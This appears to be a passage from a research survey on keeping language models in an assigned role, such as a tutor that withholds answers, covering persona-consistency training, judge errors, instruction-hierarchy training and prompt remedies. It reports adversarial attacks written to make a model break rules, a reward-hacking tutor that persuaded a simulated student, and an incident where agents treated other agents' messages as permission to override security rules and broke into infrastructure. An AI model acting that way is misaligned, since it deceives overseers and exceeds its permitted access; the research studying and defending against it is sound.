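A useful trial would train base models with and without next-latent prediction on the same long lessons, with equal text and compute. In one set of lessons, the tutors would follow the rule at the top throughout. In the other, the researchers would shuffle the rules among the lessons, so that the rule at the top did not help predict what the tutor said. If the reasoning about belief states is right, next-latent prediction should help the model keep the rule only in the first set.

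The researchers should then measure three things:

- whether a probe can tell from the hidden states during small talk if the tutor may give answers
- how much the odds of withholding the answer fall between turns 2 and 40 when the model writes the tutor's side itself
- whether the tutor still follows the rule if the software blocks access to the instruction from turn twenty onwards

The last measurement would show whether later parts of the conversation contain information about the duty or the model goes back to the instruction each time. The researchers should also give both models the same post-training and repeat the tests, since an advantage in the base model might disappear once both have learned to be assistants. A failure at 1 billion parameters would be weak evidence about larger models, because multi-token prediction made small models worse at code but large ones better.

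## Training for role stability after pretraining

Pretraining teaches a model what recorded tutors do, including those who give in and hand over the answer. Post-training can instead score replies by what a tutor should do. If the score covers a whole reply or conversation, a tutor that hands over the answer can lose its entire reward, whereas the next-token loss gives the words that reveal the answer the same weight as any others. In reinforcement learning, the model also writes its own side of the conversation, so it practises continuing from its earlier replies, which it never does under teacher forcing.

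### Rewarding consistency over a whole conversation

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues trained models to play three kinds of people: a patient talking to a therapist, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a partner in casual conversation. Simulated patients tend to recover from depression within a few turns, and simulated students are too easily persuaded. In earlier work on training a model to teach, the teacher could earn more reward without teaching better by persuading the simulated student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach.

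A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave each reply a 1 if it fitted the persona and a 0 if it did not. The main measure, prompt-to-line consistency, is the average of these verdicts:

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t)$$

Here $P$ is the prompt that describes the persona, $r_t$ is the speaker's reply at turn $t$, $T$ is the number of replies and $J$ is the judge's verdict. Line-to-line consistency is the share of replies that contradict none of the speaker's earlier ones. Q&A consistency measures whether the conversation so far and the persona imply the same answers to diagnostic questions, such as whether the patient feels comfortable in crowds.

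As conversations with two of the untrained models grew longer, the models' replies became less consistent with their assigned persona (prompt-to-line consistency) but more consistent with each other (line-to-line consistency). Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that replies that depart from the persona are usually still consistent with each other.

The researchers used PPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rewarding it for prompt-to-line consistency. They compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning on recorded dialogues and with KTO, which learns from recorded replies labelled good or bad. The table gives the average prompt-to-line consistency.

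| Role | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | PPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report that their method reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. By the table's figures, the share of inconsistent replies fell by 95% for the chat partner, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient. The 55% may instead refer to the chat partner's consistency score, which rose by 58.5%.

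Imitating recorded dialogues worked just as well as reinforcement learning for the chat partner, but it made the patient less consistent. The patient trained with reinforcement learning still drifted, from 0.953 in conversations of 10 turns to 0.877 in those of 60, though the untrained one fell further, from 0.738 to 0.571. There were only ten test conversations at each length. They used existing personas, so the results don't show whether the models would be as consistent in an unfamiliar role.

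### The role or the judge

A model trained on a judge's scores may learn to earn high scores instead of learning the role. On prompt-to-line consistency, the judge's ratings matched those of human raters 90% of the time for students and 88% for patients, but only 75% for chat partners.

In one of the published conversations, the judge makes a clear error. The patient, Alex, is an IT technician with severe imposter syndrome who puts every success down to luck. Alex tells the therapist it feels as if "one wrong move and everything will come crashing down". The judge marks this as out of character because it expresses a fear of failure instead of self-doubt. But someone with imposter syndrome might well say that, and training on this verdict would make the model playing Alex less likely to say it.

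Another patient, Henry, hides his feelings behind jokes. He deflects the therapist's first few questions, then admits that he is afraid of being exposed. The judge marks the admission as inconsistent, although therapy is partly meant to help guarded patients open up. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may penalise justified changes.

After training, another judge model gave the patient only 40% for adaptivity and 50% for coherence. The untrained patient has no such ratings, so training may not have caused the low scores. Abdulhai and colleagues also report that human raters confirmed the gains in consistency on a small sample of dialogues. The models probably learned to stay closer to their personas, but the judge's consistency scores may exaggerate how much.

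Judge models can make similar mistakes about other role failures. When Luo and Laban relabelled the speakers in their simulations, a judge model still reported echoing in 3% to 24% of conversations, depending on the pair of models, while human reviewers found none. A model trained on that judge's scores would lose reward for echoing that hadn't happened.

The judge compares each reply only with the prompt, so it would also miss a tutor's broken promise or a series of hints that together give away the answer.

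Researchers could train a tutor with one judge, then test it with a different judge and with people who don't know which tutor was trained. The test should include cases where the right reply looks wrong. For example, if the school allows the tutor to confirm an answer once the pupil has solved the equation, a tutor that only learned to score well with a strict judge might still refuse to confirm it.

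### Rewarding the user's eventual goal

Staying in character doesn't ensure that a conversation achieves anything. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, train a model on how the conversation is likely to turn out after each reply. For the reply at turn $j$, the reward is

$$\mathrm{MR}_j=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(f\mid t_{1:j})}\left[R^*(t_{1:j}\cup f\mid g)\right]$$

where $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including that reply, $f$ is a possible continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. $R^*$ scores the whole conversation. It combines success at the task with a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation is, minus a penalty for length. To estimate the average, the software has another model play the user and continues the conversation several times.

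Suppose a pupil asks for the answer to an equation. A judge that scores each reply on its own gives 0.9 to a reply with the answer and 0.6 to a hint. In ten simulated continuations of each reply, the pupil solves the next equation twice after the answer and six times after the hint. The hint therefore earns more reward than the answer if the model is trained on the pupil's later success, but less if it is trained on the judge's scores.

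Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. The table shows one that used DPO, which makes the better of two replies more probable. The middle column shows the original model when prompted to ask clarifying questions.

| Task | Before | Prompt only | After training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing (similarity to the target document, 0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming (% passed) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
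| Maths (% correct) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

Averaged over the three tasks, the trained model scored 18.5% higher than the prompted model in relative terms, though the absolute gains were only a few points. A study in which 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant gives better evidence, because it didn't depend on a simulated user. The trained model raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

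The simulations ran at most three turns ahead, and within that range longer ones generally worked better. A tutor's first hint may not help until thirty turns later, and simulating that far for every reply would take a lot of compute. The result also depends on how realistic the simulated pupil is, because almost any reply will seem to work on a pupil who learns too easily.

A pupil may only want to finish the homework, while the school wants the pupil to learn. Training for the pupil's goal would teach the tutor to give answers, so the developer would have to define the goal $g$ as the school's purpose.

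### Ranking instructions by their source

A language model acting as a tutor has to know whose instructions take priority when the school and the pupil want different things. Mistakes can be serious. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa et al., 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an evaluation. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override their security rules.

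Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool. They describe the ranking in terms of a set of acceptable replies, $A$, which at first contains every possible reply. Starting with the highest-ranking source, each source $k$ narrows the set to replies that also satisfy its own instructions, $R_k$:

$$A_k=A_{k-1}\cap R_k$$

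If that would leave no replies at all, the model ignores the source's instructions and the set stays as it was.

If the school forbids giving the answer and the pupil asks for a hint in French, the tutor can satisfy both. If the pupil asks for the answer, the tutor follows the school's rule. Under a literal reading of the formula, the tutor would also ignore a request for French made in the same message as the request for the answer, whereas a sensible tutor would decline in French.

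Guo and colleagues avoided relying on a judge by using tasks that ordinary code can grade, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. An attacker model wrote messages to make GPT-5-Mini break these rules, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. Guo and colleagues also used tasks that penalised needless refusals, because otherwise a model could learn to refuse whenever a password appeared.

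Average performance on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and performance against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. One drawback was that the model's answers to a set of typical ChatGPT questions beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%.

One of the tests closely resembles the algebra lesson. The instructions contain the secret answer to a maths question, and the user tries to extract it from the model, which may give hints. When the answer was in the system message, GPT-5-Mini passed 96% of the time before training and 99% after. So a model can learn to guard an answer very reliably, but code can check whether a reply contains the answer far more easily than whether a series of hints has given too much away.

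*HIPO* (2026) uses separate judges for obedience to the system prompt and usefulness to the user, because a single judge mixes the two up. It maximises usefulness while keeping average obedience above a threshold. Because the threshold applies only to the average, a model acting as a tutor could still break a system prompt rule in a few lessons if it was obedient enough in the others.

In one of Chen and colleagues' training examples, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model should put tags around the user's instruction without carrying it out. The researchers used code to compute the right and wrong replies for 9,544 such pairs of messages.

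Chen and colleagues then measured conflict resistance, which is a model's performance when instructions conflict divided by its performance when they don't. If a model succeeds 80% of the time without a conflict and 60% with one, its resistance is 75%. Training raised average resistance by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B, on tests that included tool use and other languages. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed little, by +1.7 and −1.1 points respectively. They did not test attacks designed specifically against the trained models.

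These methods have not solved the problem in current models. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) found that leading models were still uneven at ranking instructions. Ranking sources also can't settle every question of responsibility. For example, when Alice's colleague tells an assistant to drop a promise to Alice, both people may be writing as users and so have the same rank, and even someone who outranks Alice may have no right to cancel the promise.

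### Adding the source to every token

A model can follow a ranking only if it knows where each instruction came from. In an ordinary chat template, markers at the edges of a message carry this information, and the word "answer" starts with the same internal representation whether the school or the pupil wrote it. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) changes this by adding a learned vector for the source to every token:

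$$E_{\text{final}}(x_t)=E_{\text{token}}(x_t)+E_{\text{source}}(h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token and $h_t$ is its source, such as system or user. The model learns the source vectors during instruction tuning. According to figures quoted in the discussion of *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection*, the method raised average robust accuracy by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another. Robust accuracy measures how often a model still does the right task when the input contains an instruction it should ignore.

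Other versions mark the source differently. *ASIDE* (2025) applies a fixed rotation to the representation of every token that is data rather than an instruction. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) uses a second learned vector alongside the first, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines source vectors with preference training to cover five ranks of instruction.

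One reason to mark every token is that training alone can teach shortcuts. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models fine-tuned to separate system from user text often relied on the type of task or on how close the text was to the beginning of the input. Such a model might obey a pupil whose message came unusually early. More varied training data reduced each shortcut, but the paper warns of an endless cycle of finding and patching new shortcuts. A better fix was to change the position numbers that the model receives with its tokens, which made the two roles easier to tell apart.

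Source vectors might also help with a weakness of Qwen3.8-27B, which mostly stopped recognising its own messages when researchers removed an empty block from its template. Source vectors put a signal on every token, so the model would rely less on any one marker. However, the published gains are in resisting misplaced instructions, and a model that recognises a promise as its own may still fail to keep it.

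### When training loosens a role

Training that corrects one fault can weaken a role that the reward doesn't cover. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to stop models from siding too readily with users who describe a personal conflict. The method has a model identify other people affected by the conflict, write ten possible answers and simulate which answers each person would reject. It then trains the model to prefer answers that everyone accepts.

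The training greatly reduced sycophancy. When users said they intended to do something harmful, four models endorsed the plan 3.4% of the time on average, down from 34.4%. But Qwen3-8B sometimes began to answer as a character in the user's story, for instance by describing its own hurt feelings. It did this in 26.7% of replies to harmful plans and 3.4% of replies to general requests for advice.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the training objective, which can be written as

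$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the user's message, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $|y_w|$ is its length in tokens and $\pi$ is the model's probability for it. The DPO term makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The other term is the ordinary next-token loss on the preferred answer, with weight $\alpha$. On requests for advice, the rate of role confusion rose with this weight:

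| $\alpha$ | Replies as a character in the story |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 7.8% |
| 0.7 | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 12.9% |

To get enough answers that criticised the user, the method prompted the model to write some of them from the other people's perspectives. The next-token term trains the model to imitate preferred answers word for word, so it may have learned to use those people's voices as well as their criticisms. However, a larger $\alpha$ also tended to change the model's advice more, so the confusion could be a side effect of stronger training in general. Training at the same $\alpha$ without the answers written from other perspectives would help separate these explanations.

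An extra round of training reduced role confusion from 26.7% to 4.9% for harmful plans and from 3.4% to 0.6% for advice. The original model, kept frozen, sorted sampled answers into those written as an assistant and those written as someone in the story, and the trained model learned to prefer the assistant's. These rates come from a different judge, GPT-5 mini, so the improvement wasn't limited to what the original model could detect.

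### Remedies that leave the weights alone

Schools and other operators often can't retrain the model they use, but they can change what it reads. Leins and colleagues compared reminders that differed in timing and content in their conversations with simulated ADHD students. Some reminders came on a fixed schedule, and others only when the student's symptom score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its first value. The table shows how many points the score fell every four turns, once reminders could take effect.

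| Text added | Timing | Median number of reminders | Points lost per four turns |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 0 | 2.39 |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 3 | 1.86 |
| Two-sentence reminder | After drift | 5 | 1.74 |
| Full persona | Fixed | 3 | 1.56 |
| Full persona | After drift | 4 | 1.47 |
| Instruction about specific behaviours | After drift | 3 | 0.32 |

The content of the reminders mattered much more than their timing. A reminder triggered by drift comes only after the drift has happened, and scores crossed the threshold so often that this approach didn't reduce the number of reminders. The short reminder had no significant effect on students with moderate symptoms.

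Relabelling the speakers eliminated a different fault, echoing. Human reviewers had found echoing in 9% to 82% of Luo and Laban's conversations with the usual labels, depending on the pair of models. Relabelling had a smaller effect on persona drift, and for one model it produced no reliable change in how the character described its motivation.

When a remedy works without changing the weights, the model must already have had the ability it then shows. Relabelling the speakers is the clearest case, because it adds no facts about either of them. Those models could play separate roles but didn't with the usual labels. Repeating the persona adds no new facts either, so the student models could still express symptoms that had faded from their replies.

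The instruction about specific behaviours is different because another model had already identified which behaviours had faded. The instruction's success shows that the student models could act on a correction, but not that they could have noticed they needed one. They may have lacked the ability to monitor themselves. An AI tutor could likewise know how to withhold an answer but fail to notice that its hints had started to give too much away.

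Training results also suggest that models already had part of the ability but weren't using it. Chen and colleagues trained models on puzzles about tags and letter case. The puzzles didn't involve software tools, but the models still got better at ignoring misplaced instructions in tool results. They probably already had much of the skill and learned to apply it more often. In *CollabLLM*, the prompt alone produced about a quarter to three-fifths of the gain in the table, depending on the task.

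The simulated patient is the best evidence that prompting isn't always enough. Abdulhai and colleagues reminded their models to stay in role before every reply, but the patient still scored only 0.657 without training. Llama 3.1 70B, the judge, scored 0.639 when it played the patient. Training may have added something that reminders couldn't, or it may have weakened a default cheerfulness that kept the model from using an ability it already had.

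Researchers could investigate this by training a model to stay consistent as a patient and then testing it as the algebra tutor, without training it on tutoring. If it withheld the answer longer than before, the training would have strengthened a general ability to keep to an assigned role. If it improved only as the patient, it would more likely have learned how to play a patient, or how to satisfy the judge that scored that role.
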